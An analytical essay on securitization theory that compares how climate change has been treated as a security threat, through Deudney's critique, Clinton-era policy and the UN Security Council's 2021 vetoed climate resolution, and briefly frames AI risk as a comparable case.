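# Lessons for AI from the treatment of climate change and pandemics as security threats

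## What it means to treat an issue as a security threat

In international relations, securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Governments have always treated invasion this way. Since about 1989, as the Cold War ended, governments, activists and scholars have argued over whether to treat climate change and infectious disease the same way. The argument has reached defence ministries and the UN Security Council, whose members have debated HIV/AIDS, Ebola and climate change. Supporters wanted the urgency and budgets that governments reserve for war, while opponents expected soldiers, closed borders and scapegoating. A similar argument has now begun over artificial intelligence (AI), and the two older cases offer more than three decades of evidence.

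### How a claim of danger becomes a security issue

The textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, traces the word "securitization" to a 1989 working paper by Ole Wæver, a researcher at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen. Scholars at the time disagreed over whether the study of security should keep to military force or also cover poverty, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that those who wanted to widen the field assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better.

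Wæver based his alternative on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some sentences do something instead of describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Wæver argued that "security" works in the same way. When a state's representative calls a development a security problem, the official moves it into a special category and claims the right to use any means necessary to stop it. On this account, the claim has force because a security problem is one that could end the state's ability to govern itself. A state that has lost that ability cannot decide anything else, so the problem takes priority over all others.

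Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In the theory, a speaker, such as a politician, bureaucracy, lobbyist or pressure group, tells an audience, such as a parliament or a public, that something faces a threat to its existence and calls for emergency measures. The thing said to be threatened, usually a state or a nation, is called the referent object. The claim on its own is only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization if the audience accepts it, which in practice means that people tolerate the breaking of rules they would otherwise expect their government to keep.

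The 1998 book also lists three conditions that help a claim succeed, which Stritzel (2007) quotes in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*. The claim has to follow the grammar of security, a language of survival, urgency and priority over everything else. The audience has to see the speaker as having authority. And features of the threat itself may make the claim easier or harder to believe.

Suppose a fungus is killing wheat in a country that grows most of its own food. At first only plant inspectors deal with it. Then farmers complain, newspapers report it, and parliament debates compensation and research grants, making the blight an ordinary political issue. In spring the minister of agriculture tells parliament that the fungus will reach the central plain by July, that the nation will then go hungry, and that there is no time for the usual hearings. She asks for the power to burn infected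 fields without their owners' consent and to put soldiers on the roads. Her speech is the securitizing move, with the nation as referent object and parliament as audience. If parliament grants the powers and the public tolerates the burning, the blight has become a security issue. If parliament instead sends her request to a committee for the autumn, the blight remains a political issue, however dangerous the fungus is.

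All three conditions favour the minister. She speaks of survival and sets a deadline, her office gives her authority over farming, and anyone can see a blackened field. A soil scientist who warned that the land was losing a little fertility each year would have a harder time, even if the loss would do more damage in the end. The minister also takes a risk, because, as Wæver observed, a security claim can fail and the speaker stakes some authority on it.

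Critics have found the audience the weakest part of the theory. Stritzel argued that in real cases it is often unclear which audience matters, what follows if there are several, and when an audience counts as persuaded. He also doubted that a model of speaker and listener fits a dictatorship, where people may stay silent out of fear. In the example, parliament might accept the minister's claim while the farmers reject it, a mixed result called partial securitization.

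Other critics thought the theory paid too much attention to speeches. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, called it too narrow because it looked mainly at what dominant actors say and the moment they say it. Many later scholars study routine bureaucratic work instead. Baele and Thomson's examples include building border fences, linking security databases with ordinary ones, and founding specialist institutions. These can lead people to see an issue as a threat without any dramatic announcement. In the wheat country, a plant-health office might start passing the names of grain importers to the border police without a minister declaring an emergency. Routine work matters for climate change and disease because much of the activity there consists of planning documents and outbreak surveillance.

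### Whether emergency treatment can be justified

The founders of the theory did not regard securitization as an achievement. Wæver had developed his ideas by watching communist governments in Eastern Europe, which treated protest and most contact with Western society as dangers to the survival of the state. This gave rulers an excuse to act against anyone who overstepped the limits. Western politicians who favoured détente, the easing of Cold War tension, tried to make those rulers feel less threatened, hoping they would handle more questions by ordinary means. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" In 1989 the security claim stopped working because the ruling elites had lost confidence and nobody at the top wanted to be the one to call for order.

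Wæver concluded from this history that security, contrary to everyday usage, still involves a security problem. It differs from insecurity in that there is some response to the problem. Both leave people thinking in terms of threat and defence, so he considered it better for the question of security not to arise. The 1998 book accordingly treated securitization as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics. Duck of Minerva's *Do we need a theory of securitization?*, a contribution to an online forum, describes the theory's built-in policy advice as treating the environment as the environment and religion as religion.

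A more practical objection is that a security claim gives the government a reason to skip legislators' questions, which slow down normal politics in a democracy. Officials largely decide what counts as security, so those in power can use the word to take control of an issue. This is a serious worry, but Wæver's main evidence for it came from one-party states that used the label against their own citizens, and an elected parliament facing an epidemic is in a different position.

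The political scientist Rita Floyd started from just such a case. In her introduction to Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022), *The morality of security*, a symposium on her 2019 book, she argued that emergency measures are sometimes permissible, for instance against a widespread and highly lethal disease, and that scholars lacked a way to tell the justified cases from the rest. She adapted one from the old tradition of thought about just war. Five conditions govern the decision to start:

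- The threat to survival, or to the essential character of the thing under threat, must be real and sufficiently probable.
- The referent object must deserve defence, which for a political order means that it meets the basic needs of its own people and respects those of outsiders.
- The speaker must sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good must be greater than the expected harm.
- Emergency treatment must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

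Further conditions apply once the measures are under way. The measures must aim only at the threat, do as little harm overall as possible and respect certain human rights. When the threat has gone, the people in charge must end the emergency, ideally by a public declaration. Meeting the first five conditions makes emergency action permissible, but Floyd holds in *When is securitization morally required* that it becomes a duty only as a last resort. The fifth condition is the hardest to meet for a problem like climate change, because it requires comparing emergency action with taxes, regulation and treaties, and people disagree about how much those could achieve.

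Among her critics in the symposium, the criminologist Ian Loader agreed that scholars tend to assume, without showing it, that a given alarm is exaggerated. Another critic, the law professor Fiona de Londras, doubted that "emergency" describes what governments now do in the name of security. She pointed to counterterrorism. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every member state to change its criminal law. Those changes had no end date, and the Council has always renewed the temporary mandates of the related committees. If exceptional measures become permanent in this way, a rule that governments must end them once the danger has passed is hard to apply.

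Paul Roe went further and questioned whether securitization has to be harmful at all. *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* (Roe 2012) disputes Claudia Aradau's argument that security always means rushed decisions and always makes enemies of some group. Replying to Floyd in the 2022 symposium, Roe noted that parliaments often debate and pass emergency laws, and that slow, normal debate can also end in cruel policies. He then distinguished three ways of making people secure, of which only the first, eliminating the threat, resembles war. In his example of a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people, the police can eliminate the threat by arresting the burglars, householders can manage it with fences and alarms, or the city can change the relationship that produced the crime by opening youth centres that teach a trade.

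Wæver and Roe disagree about how much the past use of the word "security" determines what it means now. For Wæver, talk of security brings with it ideas of the state, its defence and its opponents, whatever a well-meaning speaker intends. Roe thinks this depends on how people use the word. Theory cannot settle the disagreement, but looking at what happened when people applied the word to climate change or a virus can help.

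### National, global and risk framings

The wheat blight example can also illustrate four terms for the alternatives. National securitization means framing a danger as a threat to one's own nation, usually with a rival in mind. The minister would be doing this if she accused a neighbouring country of letting infected grain across the border, and the natural remedies would then be trade bans and retaliation.

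Macrosecuritization frames a danger as a threat to humanity, or to some other community larger than the state. The term comes from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Their earlier work had placed most security politics at the level of states and similar groups, partly because such groups easily see one another as threats and partly because claims on behalf of the whole world have trouble finding an audience. The 2009 article revised that view, but the difficulty of finding an audience remained. No world parliament exists to grant emergency powers, and the political scientist Nathan Sears has offered a theory of why these claims fail. Climate change is a common example of macrosecuritization. *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, by Kristensen and Mortensgaard, shows how the idea of a planetary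 threat has shaped the way people see the ice sheet, both as a danger to distant coasts and as something in danger itself.

Desecuritization happens when an issue returns from emergency treatment to normal politics, or leaves the security agenda. The founders of the theory usually welcomed it, but it can happen for different reasons. Parliament may let the minister's powers lapse because resistant wheat has solved the problem, or a new government may lose interest while the fungus is still spreading.

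Risk framing presents a danger as something to manage in advance through ordinary policy, without an enemy or an emergency. In the example, it would mean inspections, crop insurance and money for plant breeding. Roe, drawing on the work of Olaf Corry, explains that such a policy acts on the conditions that make harm possible, because the source and timing of the harm are unknown. He also warns that arguments about risk can be used to justify war. One argument for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was the risk that Iraqi weapons might one day reach terrorist groups that nobody could yet name.

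### Five questions for comparing the cases

The first benefit that advocates of a security framing promise is more attention to the issue. Whether attention rose is easy to check by counting speeches and meetings. It is harder to know how much of the attention came from the framing, because an epidemic that kills thousands of people will get into the news whatever it is called.

One test of whether governments treat an issue as a security threat is whether they spend money on it. A payment is stronger evidence than a pledge, and new money is stronger evidence than money that a government has moved from another health or environment programme.

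Success depends partly on whether states cooperate. Governments that see a threat to everyone might share vaccines, data or the cost of cutting emissions, but governments that see a threat to the nation might equally put their own people first. They take the danger seriously in both cases, so a rise in spending alone is weak evidence of success.

Wæver warned that security language still calls up an image of defence and gives the state an important role in providing it. The practical questions are whether armies or civilian agencies took charge, and whether the measures protected the people in most danger.

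How long an issue is treated as a security threat matters. When an emergency ends, budgets and political interest may end with it, sometimes before the problem is solved. De Londras's account of counterterrorism points to the opposite danger, of powers and institutions that nobody can dismantle. A good result would leave behind the capacity to deal with the problem, but not permanent emergency rule.

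None of the cases has a control group. For example, we cannot observe how the 2014 Ebola epidemic would have gone without the Security Council's involvement. Similar findings across several cases are therefore stronger evidence than a striking finding in one.

### Why compare AI with climate change and disease

AI risk is the danger of severe, large-scale harm from advanced AI, through misuse, loss of control or a gradual loss of human influence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the theory's terms, this was about half of a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, because it named a threat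 to survival but asked for no emergency measures. The statement did not mention climate change, but that comparison is also useful, because climate change too crosses borders and governments have spent decades deciding whether to treat it as an emergency. Wæver described security as a field built around contests between opposing wills. A virus or a warming atmosphere has no will, whereas companies and governments build AI on purpose, and several of them are rivals. This makes it easier for a speaker to name an enemy when the threat is AI.

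## The argument against linking the environment to national security

In the late 1980s, several American writers proposed that the United States treat environmental damage as a threat to its national security. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist then at Princeton University, argued against them in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990), published in the journal *Millennium*, and in a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the next year. He agreed that the damage was serious, but he thought that calling it a security threat misdescribed it and would make it harder to repair. Some of his reasons were predictions that can be checked against the events of the following decade.

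### The proposal to redefine security

The best-known proposal to link the environment to national security is *Redefining Security*, which Jessica Tuchman Mathews of the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1989. She wrote that American policymakers had widened their idea of national security in the 1970s to include the international economy, and would now have to widen it again to include resources, the environment and population. She argued that environmental damage causes political unrest by weakening the economy. Clearing a forest, for example, ruins the soil and reduces harvests, which hurts the economy and leads to unrest. Norman Myers and Michael Renner made similar proposals the same year, and Senator Al Gore soon called for a "strategic environment initiative".

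In *On the Threshold*, the Toronto political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon (1991) explained why the idea of linking the environment to national security caught on when it did. The end of the Cold War had left room for other subjects, and the North American summer of 1988 was unusually hot and dry. He gave more weight to a change in scientific opinion. Scientists had thought the climate was fairly stable, but the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in the mid-1980s showed that natural systems could change abruptly and unpredictably under human pressure.

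Mathews proposed peaceful remedies. According to *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a series by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, she wanted economic statistics that counted the loss of natural resources, American leadership in environmental negotiations, and reforms at the State Department and the United Nations. None of these required emergency powers. In the terms of securitization theory, she claimed there was a security threat but asked for ordinary policy, which puts her close to a risk framing.

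In 1990 Congress adopted a $200 million plan by Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. That November it created the Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program (SERDP). One of the programme's purposes under the U.S. Code is to give outside researchers data on global environmental change. Deudney cited Nunn's plan as a sign that talk of environmental security had begun to affect budgets.

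### Four differences between violence and environmental harm

Deudney argued that a shared label is useful only if the two problems are alike, and he listed four ways in which they differ. One is the type of threat. Disease, ageing and accidents kill people all the time without anyone calling them threats to security, and if the term covers every cause of lower well-being, it is no longer useful for analysis. The political scientist Richard Ullman had run into this difficulty in 1983, when he defined a threat to national security partly as anything that could drastically worsen the inhabitants' quality of life within a fairly short time. That definition would cover a hurricane or a banking crash but not soil that lost its fertility over a century. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The New Security Thinking* (1998), Ullman was the most notable of several writers who later narrowed or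 withdrew their proposals. On Wæver's account, however, a definition cannot settle whether something is a security threat, because that depends on whether an audience accepts the claim that it is.

Deudney argued that pollution is not particularly national in scope. Much of it crosses borders, and where it does not, the polluters and their victims live in the same country. This describes waste dumps and eroded fields well, but it fits climate change less well. Geoffrey and David Dabelko, who reviewed the debate in 1995 for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, noted that developed countries then emitted most of the greenhouse gases, while rising seas would cost low-lying poor countries more than they could afford. The government of such a country can reasonably say that outsiders endanger its territory. The Dabelkos also observed that critics usually attacked the idea of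 *national* security, an easier target than global security. Deudney's objection is a strong argument against national securitization, but it hardly applies to macrosecuritization.

His argument about intention was stronger. Governments raise armies and plan wars deliberately, while environmental damage is nearly always a side effect of something else, such as farming or driving to work. Governments have since learned what burning coal does, so they can no longer claim ignorance of the harm their emissions cause, but there is still nobody directing a drought who could be deterred.

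The last difference is that citizens leave their defence to armed forces that are secretive, hierarchical and trained to kill, while environmental repair needs nearly everyone to take part, because it means changing how people build houses, grow food and get rid of waste. CNAS later objected, in another article in the same series, that critics had confused security policy with military policy, since development agencies and the World Bank could do much of the work. Military and intelligence agencies also proved useful for surveillance. Mansfield (2004), in *Environment and security*, records that American intelligence agencies monitored illegal drift-net fishing, and that the CIA helped the Environmental Protection Agency against smugglers of ozone-destroying chemicals. But most environmental work depends on persuading people to act, such as getting a town to treat its sewage, and surveillance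 cannot do that.

### Whether environmental stress leads to war

Deudney also argued that environmental damage was unlikely to cause wars between states. He reasoned that modern states could buy what they lacked, that industry could replace scarce materials with common ones, and that conquest had become too expensive, as France had found in Algeria and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. In the Second World War, Japan had invaded Southeast Asia for oil, tin and rubber, but by then world trade had collapsed and the colonial powers were tightening an embargo. Deudney treated Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as an exception, in which the world's fourth-largest army had faced a tiny one guarding enormous oil reserves.

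He then went through the other routes to war that environmentalists had proposed:

- Countries might fight over a shared river. But dams and pipelines are easy to destroy, so neighbours who depend on them hold each other hostage and have a reason to settle.
- Falling living standards might bring revolutions and aggressive governments. But modern offensive war takes surplus wealth and organization, which a ruined country lacks.
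- Environmental damage might weaken some states and tempt others to attack. But the economic rise of Germany and Japan after 1945 had changed the balance without a war.
- States might use force to stop a polluter, or to make one join a treaty. But any country industrial enough to matter to the atmosphere is a poor target for coercion.

Most of this reasoning is about incentives, and Deudney admitted that with some 169 states in the world there would be important exceptions. The premise about substitution is the weakest. CNAS noted that modern weapons and electronics depend on minerals that are hard to replace, such as indium, though it granted that a war over an indium mine was unlikely.

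Homer-Dixon, who ran a large research project on the question, began with more pessimistic hypotheses. In 1991 he suggested that environmental damage would reduce harvests, slow economies, displace people and disrupt social institutions, mainly in poor countries. These effects could in turn produce disputes between states, clashes between ethnic groups, or insurgencies. He did not expect the damage to lead reliably to these outcomes, because technology, markets and institutions often let a society adapt. By 1994 he had case studies, which gave little support to the idea that states fight over renewable resources such as water and cropland. He did find that scarcity was an underlying cause of persistent violence inside states. He also played down the role of climate change and ozone loss in conflicts over the coming decades.

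Homer-Dixon's results agreed with Deudney's claim about wars between states, and they added a kind of violence that Deudney had said little about. It is less clear what they showed about that violence, partly because Homer-Dixon defined scarcity to include population growth and the unequal distribution of a resource as well as a shrinking supply. The 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras shows the problem. Salvadoran farmers had moved into Honduras in search of land, and many writers blamed overpopulation. William Durham, whose study Homer-Dixon himself described, found that the farmers migrated more because large landowners had pushed them off their land than because the population had grown. This counts as environmental scarcity under Homer-Dixon's definition, even though land reform might have solved it.

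Marc Levy (1995), in *Is the Environment a National Security Issue?*, objected that Homer-Dixon's team had chosen places that had both environmental stress and violence. Such a design can show how the two might be connected, but not how often stress leads to violence or why it usually doesn't. Levy wanted comparisons between societies with similar environmental problems and different amounts of conflict. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* describes him as also unpersuaded by the broader case for redefining national security, in which Mathews and Myers wanted the loss of species and soil treated as seriously as the war in Bosnia. Governments had in any case already agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals through an ordinary environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

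Other critics disputed the direction of the effect. Barnett (2000), in *Destabilizing the environment–conflict thesis*, argued that water shortage is as likely to lead neighbours to negotiate as to fight, citing the Okavango River, which Angola, Namibia and Botswana share. He also complained that Western authors assumed poor people would turn violent when resources ran short but almost never assumed this of people in rich countries. The economist Paul Collier analysed 47 civil wars between 1965 and 1999 and found that countries dependent on exports of primary commodities, such as oil or minerals, had a higher risk of war. This suggests that rebels may be fighting over valuable resources rather than because of shortages.

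Later research has mostly focused on climate. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, questioned 11 experts from several disciplines about armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 percent. They ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as more important than climate. They were more worried about the future. On average, they put the chance that climate would substantially raise the risk of conflict at 13 percent with about 2°C of warming and 26 percent with about 4°C. These figures are judgements by people who had read the same conflicting studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 separate measurements would be.

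The dispute over Syria shows how hard a single case is to settle. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in 2015 that warming had made the severe drought before the civil war two to three times more likely, that the drought had driven as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside, and that their arrival in cities had added to the unrest of 2011. In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017), Jan Selby and colleagues found no clear evidence that human-caused warming was behind the drought, thought that the drought had displaced far fewer people, and found no solid evidence that the migrants had helped to start the war. Kelley and others defended the link in the same journal. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in its 2022 report on climate impacts that other factors dominate as causes of civil conflict. It judged that extreme weather had made conflicts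 slightly longer, worse or more frequent in some regions, but that the statistical association was weak.

Deudney has so far been right about wars between states. The nearest thing to an environmental war between rich countries in the 1990s was probably the "Turbot War" of 1995, a quarrel between Canada and Spain over fishing in the North Atlantic. It involved some shots and a seized ship, and ended in new fishing rules. He has been less right about violence within states, since climate and scarcity do appear to contribute to it, though usually as minor causes.

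### What the Clinton administration built

The proposal Deudney had opposed became American policy after Bill Clinton took office in January 1993, with Gore as vice president. The administration set up a directorate for global environmental affairs at the National Security Council, appointed a deputy under secretary of defense for environmental security, and created the post of under secretary of state for global affairs. The intelligence agencies formed an environmental task force to find secret data they could release to scientists. The best-known result was Medea, a project Gore had started, in which CIA analysts and civilian scientists examined archived satellite images for evidence of deforestation and climate change.

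The policy then gained a popular theory from "The Coming Anarchy", an article by the journalist Robert Kaplan in the *Atlantic Monthly* of February 1994. Kaplan described collapsing states in West Africa and declared the environment the national security issue of the coming century. Geoffrey Dabelko recounts in *The Environmental Factor* that Kaplan compared Homer-Dixon with George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the Cold War policy of containment. Under Secretary of State Timothy Wirth had the article sent to every American embassy, and Gore asked the CIA for a study of why states fail. Homer-Dixon's careful statements about intervening factors mostly dropped out as his thesis spread. Richard Matthew's *In Defense of Environment and Security Research* (2002) complained that both officials and critics had come to treat a simplified version of that thesis as though it were the whole field.

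In April 1996 Secretary of State Warren Christopher promised to bring environmental issues into the mainstream of foreign policy. The State Department then planned "environmental hubs" in important embassies and began an annual report on environmental diplomacy. That year the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency also signed an agreement to cooperate on environmental security. Christopher's successor, Madeleine Albright, had already called environmental degradation "a real threat to our national security", as Simmons recalls in a foreword for the Wilson Center.

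Most of the money went to less global work, such as cleaning up military bases and nuclear waste, obeying pollution laws and preventing new pollution. The Congressional Research Service (2000) put the 2000 budget for the environmental programmes of the Pentagon and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites at $9.70 billion. Little of this spending was due to the security framing. The Pentagon's main clean-up account had already grown from about $600 million in 1990 to $1.6 billion in 1993, before Clinton's appointees arrived, because environmental law applied to military bases and Congress was closing many of them.

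Spending on environmental problems abroad, by contrast, fell. Conca reported in the 1998 essay *The Environment-Security Trap* that the United States gave the former Soviet states $75 million for environmental work in 1995 and $10 million two years later. It was also $100 million behind on its commitments to the Global Environment Facility, the main international fund for such projects. The security framing did not cause these shortfalls, since Republicans hostile to foreign aid controlled Congress from 1995, but its supporters had hoped it would prevent them, and it did not.

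Nunn's programme, SERDP, also turned towards the military's own environmental problems. Congress funded it generously, but the Pentagon's 1994 budget request covered only clean-up and left out the gathering of environmental data. The Senate committee accepted that this was an oversight. SERDP still exists, and now describes its work as solving the Defense Department's own environmental problems while sustaining military readiness.

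### Urgency and blame

Deudney had expected the sense of urgency to fade. He wrote that people will make sacrifices in a crisis, but they want it resolved and soon lose patience, so alternating between alarm and inattention is a poor way to change habits permanently. He also thought hurried programmes tend to be bad, and cited the synthetic fuels project and the complicated price controls that followed the 1970s energy crisis.

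Interest did fade, after a peak that Mansfield, a former senior official of the UN Environment Programme, dated to the mid- and late 1990s. George W. Bush's administration gave the subject a lower priority, and after the attacks of September 2001 officials turned to terrorism, a more obvious enemy, and to Afghanistan and Iraq. Deudney had expected the public to lose patience, but nobody had mobilized the public, so the loss of interest was among officials. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that disliked the policy, observed that most people did not know their government treated the environment as a security matter. Without public mobilization, there were also no crash programmes.

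A security label does not always lose its effect, either. President Eisenhower defended the interstate highways as a military necessity, and they long outlasted that argument. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Roads and schools, like base clean-up in the 1990s, had local beneficiaries who wanted the money to continue, whereas a forest in another country had few supporters in Congress. CNAS concluded in 2009 that Mathews had won the debate, because Congress and the executive branch increasingly required the Pentagon to plan for environmental change. This is good evidence that her vocabulary had spread, but weaker evidence that it would last, since another administration took climate change out of defence planning in 2025.

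Deudney's most accurate prediction was about blame. He argued that nationalism needs foreigners, but that "we" are usually the culprits in environmental matters, so Americans might come to worry more about deforestation in Brazil than about their own. Christopher's 1996 speech came close to this. Conca found that it dwelt on population and resource use in countries from China and Mexico to Rwanda and Haiti. It never mentioned the industrialized countries as a threat to global ecosystems, although they produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of all major pollutants. The State Department's first annual report also left out the American share of the problem. These were the administration's main statements on the subject, so the omission is hard to attribute to a speechwriter's carelessness. A foreign-policy department habitually looks abroad, which supports Deudney's argument against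 making it responsible for environmental problems.

His worst fear, that one country would use environmental damage as a reason to intervene in another, did not come true. The closest case is Haiti, where American troops landed in September 1994. The Dabelkos counted ruined soil and forests among the causes of the poverty that led Haitians to flee by boat, and the arrival of those boats in Florida helped prompt the intervention. But its declared purpose was to restore Haiti's elected president. Even the Cato Institute, which warned that environmental security might draw the United States into other countries' affairs, described the practical activities under that name as "still fairly limited".

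## Climate change at the UN Security Council, 2007 to today

In January 1992 the leaders of the countries on the UN Security Council met as a group for the first time. They declared that instability in several non-military fields, including the "ecological" one, had become a threat to peace and security. This was close to the wider idea of security that Mathews had proposed in 1989. However, the Council did not debate climate change until 2007.

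The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent members that can veto resolutions (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom). The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows it to impose sanctions or authorize force. The Charter never defines such a threat, so the Council decides for itself what counts as one, according to *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2021), a study by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. This makes the Council the nearest thing to a world parliament that could accept a claim of danger to humanity. The veto also partly answers Stritzel's question about which audience matters, because one permanent member can defeat a resolution.

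### From a first debate to a first draft

The United Kingdom held the Council's rotating presidency in April 2007 and used it to convene an open debate on energy, security and climate. Two years later, twelve Pacific island states took the subject to the General Assembly. According to Climate Diplomacy, an online platform on climate and foreign policy, they won a resolution asking the Secretary-General for a comprehensive report. The report, published in September 2009, acknowledged that many people saw climate change as a "threat multiplier", meaning something that makes existing threats worse.

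In July 2011 Germany arranged a second debate, and this one produced a presidential statement, a text that all members agree to without a vote. The Council expressed concern that climate change might, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats to peace. It also reaffirmed that the key instrument for dealing with climate change was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which nearly all states negotiate emission cuts and climate aid by consensus. The statement was modest, but the Council has not agreed on another text about climate and security in general since then.

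Supporters had more success with decisions on particular places. A March 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad Basin became a model for later wording, and more of the Council's decisions then began to mention drought, floods and other climate pressures. The number of such decisions peaked at 20 in 2021, according to the Climate Security Mechanism's *Tracking the Security Council's Practice on Climate, Peace and Security*. Most concerned Somalia, Haiti, West Africa, Sudan and South Sudan. The 2021 resolutions on Cyprus and Iraq were the first to recognize the effects of climate change outside Africa, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). In practice, such a reference gives a UN mission a task. In its 2022 mandate for South Sudan, for example, the Council told peacekeepers to assess climate risks as part of their work on getting humanitarian aid delivered.

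Germany tried for a general resolution in 2020 and gave up when the first Trump administration said it would block any such text. After the change of government in Washington, Ireland and Niger revived the idea and held a first reading with the whole Council on 30 September 2021. Twelve members supported a more systematic treatment of climate risks, but China had strong reservations and Russia soon refused to discuss the text any further. At the end of November the sponsors put the draft under a silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless a member objects by a deadline. China, India and Russia objected in letters that Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) describes as nearly identical. The sponsors then removed a passage about a possible special representative for climate security and called a vote for 13 December.

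### What the 2021 draft would have required

Most of the draft's requirements fell on the Secretary-General and his staff. In the text that the UN Security Council (2021) printed, the main ones were these:

- The Secretary-General would make climate-related risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict.
- Within two years he would report on how climate change affected security in the countries and regions already on the Council's agenda, and recommend responses.
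- He would include such information in his regular reports on missions, and improve the collection of data.
- He would check that peacekeeping staff had suitable training, paid for from existing budgets.

The draft resolution would also have encouraged more missions to appoint climate specialists, as the mission in Somalia had done. It contained no sanctions, limits on emissions or reference to Chapter VII. The United Nations press summary *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* wrongly placed the vote under that chapter. The draft's preamble recognized the UNFCCC and the 2015 Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiating the global response.

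In securitization theory, the draft was a weak securitizing move. It named climate change as a key risk to global peace and then provided for analysis, reporting and training, the measures a risk framing would recommend. In *Russia's 'Nyet' Does Not Mean Climate Security Is off the Security Council* (2021), the peace researchers Florian Krampe and Cedric de Coning wrote that the draft's main purpose was symbolic and that the veto was predictable.

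Twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Nine votes would normally have been enough to adopt it, but Russia's vote counted as a veto.

Sources differ on how many countries co-sponsored the draft. Krampe and de Coning wrote of at least 113 co-sponsors from outside the Council, and the UN press summary at one point gives 131. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), lists 113 sponsors, but nine of them, including Ireland and Niger, were Council members, so 104 were from outside the Council. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that 80 countries had not supported the draft and that the veto had protected them from a position imposed by others. But those 80 included France, Kenya and Viet Nam, which had just voted for the draft, so not sponsoring it is poor evidence of opposing it.

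### The reasons each side gave

Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, called the draft a modest first step that would let the Council use tools it already had. Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, said climate change was making insecurity worse in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. He answered the objection that the subject belonged elsewhere by pointing out that the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 even though the World Health Organization exists. The Council had also adopted earlier resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola, which he did not mention.

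Climate change threatens the territory of small island states. In an earlier open debate, according to a UN summary, the foreign minister of the Maldives predicted that a two-metre rise in sea level would submerge virtually the whole country. He deplored that its lakes were drying up while the Council discussed which part of the UN should act. The preamble of the 2021 draft also expressed deep concern about land lost to the sea.

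Russia's main objection was to a general and automatic link between climate and security. Nebenzia argued that because every country feels the effects of climate change, the link could become a pretext for putting any disliked government on the Council's agenda. He called it "a ticking time bomb". He also doubted that peacekeepers could assess the climate after a short training course, and thought the subject would distract the Council from the real causes of wars. Two weeks earlier, his deputy had warned that using Chapter VII on climate would be dangerous.

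India's ambassador, T.S. Tirumurti, was more concerned with who would make the decisions. He argued that the Council would leave a few states, several of them among the largest historical emitters, free to decide matters that under the UNFCCC involve every country and require consensus. He also accused developed countries of using security to hide their failure to deliver promised climate finance, and demanded $1 trillion. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, agreed that climate change could affect peace, but warned that the draft might give rich countries new excuses to avoid their responsibilities.

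The objection about finance was the most persuasive, and Kenya shared it even though it voted for the draft. Kenya did not sponsor the text, because it wanted consensus. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, recalled that at the UN climate conference in Glasgow a month earlier, some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed away from previous commitments. He asked what they could promise in New York that they could not promise in Glasgow.

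Fears of coercion had less support in the text. The Council is also very unlikely to punish the largest emitters, since several of them have vetoes. That would not reassure a small country, though, because any force or sanctions the Council did use over climate change would almost certainly target a weak state. The three objectors also wrote that there was no clear scientific background for "equating" climate change with security concerns. That is true, but the sponsors had not equated the two. They had written that climate change can contribute to the risk of conflict, which is close to what Mach's panel of experts had concluded.

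### Whether control of the agenda explains the vote

In *Who Securitizes?* (2022), Sabrina Arias, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that states try to turn an issue into a security matter when doing so would give them more control over it. Securitization theory might instead suggest that the most threatened states would make the strongest security claims. When a subject moves from the General Assembly to the Security Council, 15 states decide instead of 193, and the permanent members gain the most. States outside the Council lose influence, and may see parts of the problem they care about, such as development or human rights, pushed aside.

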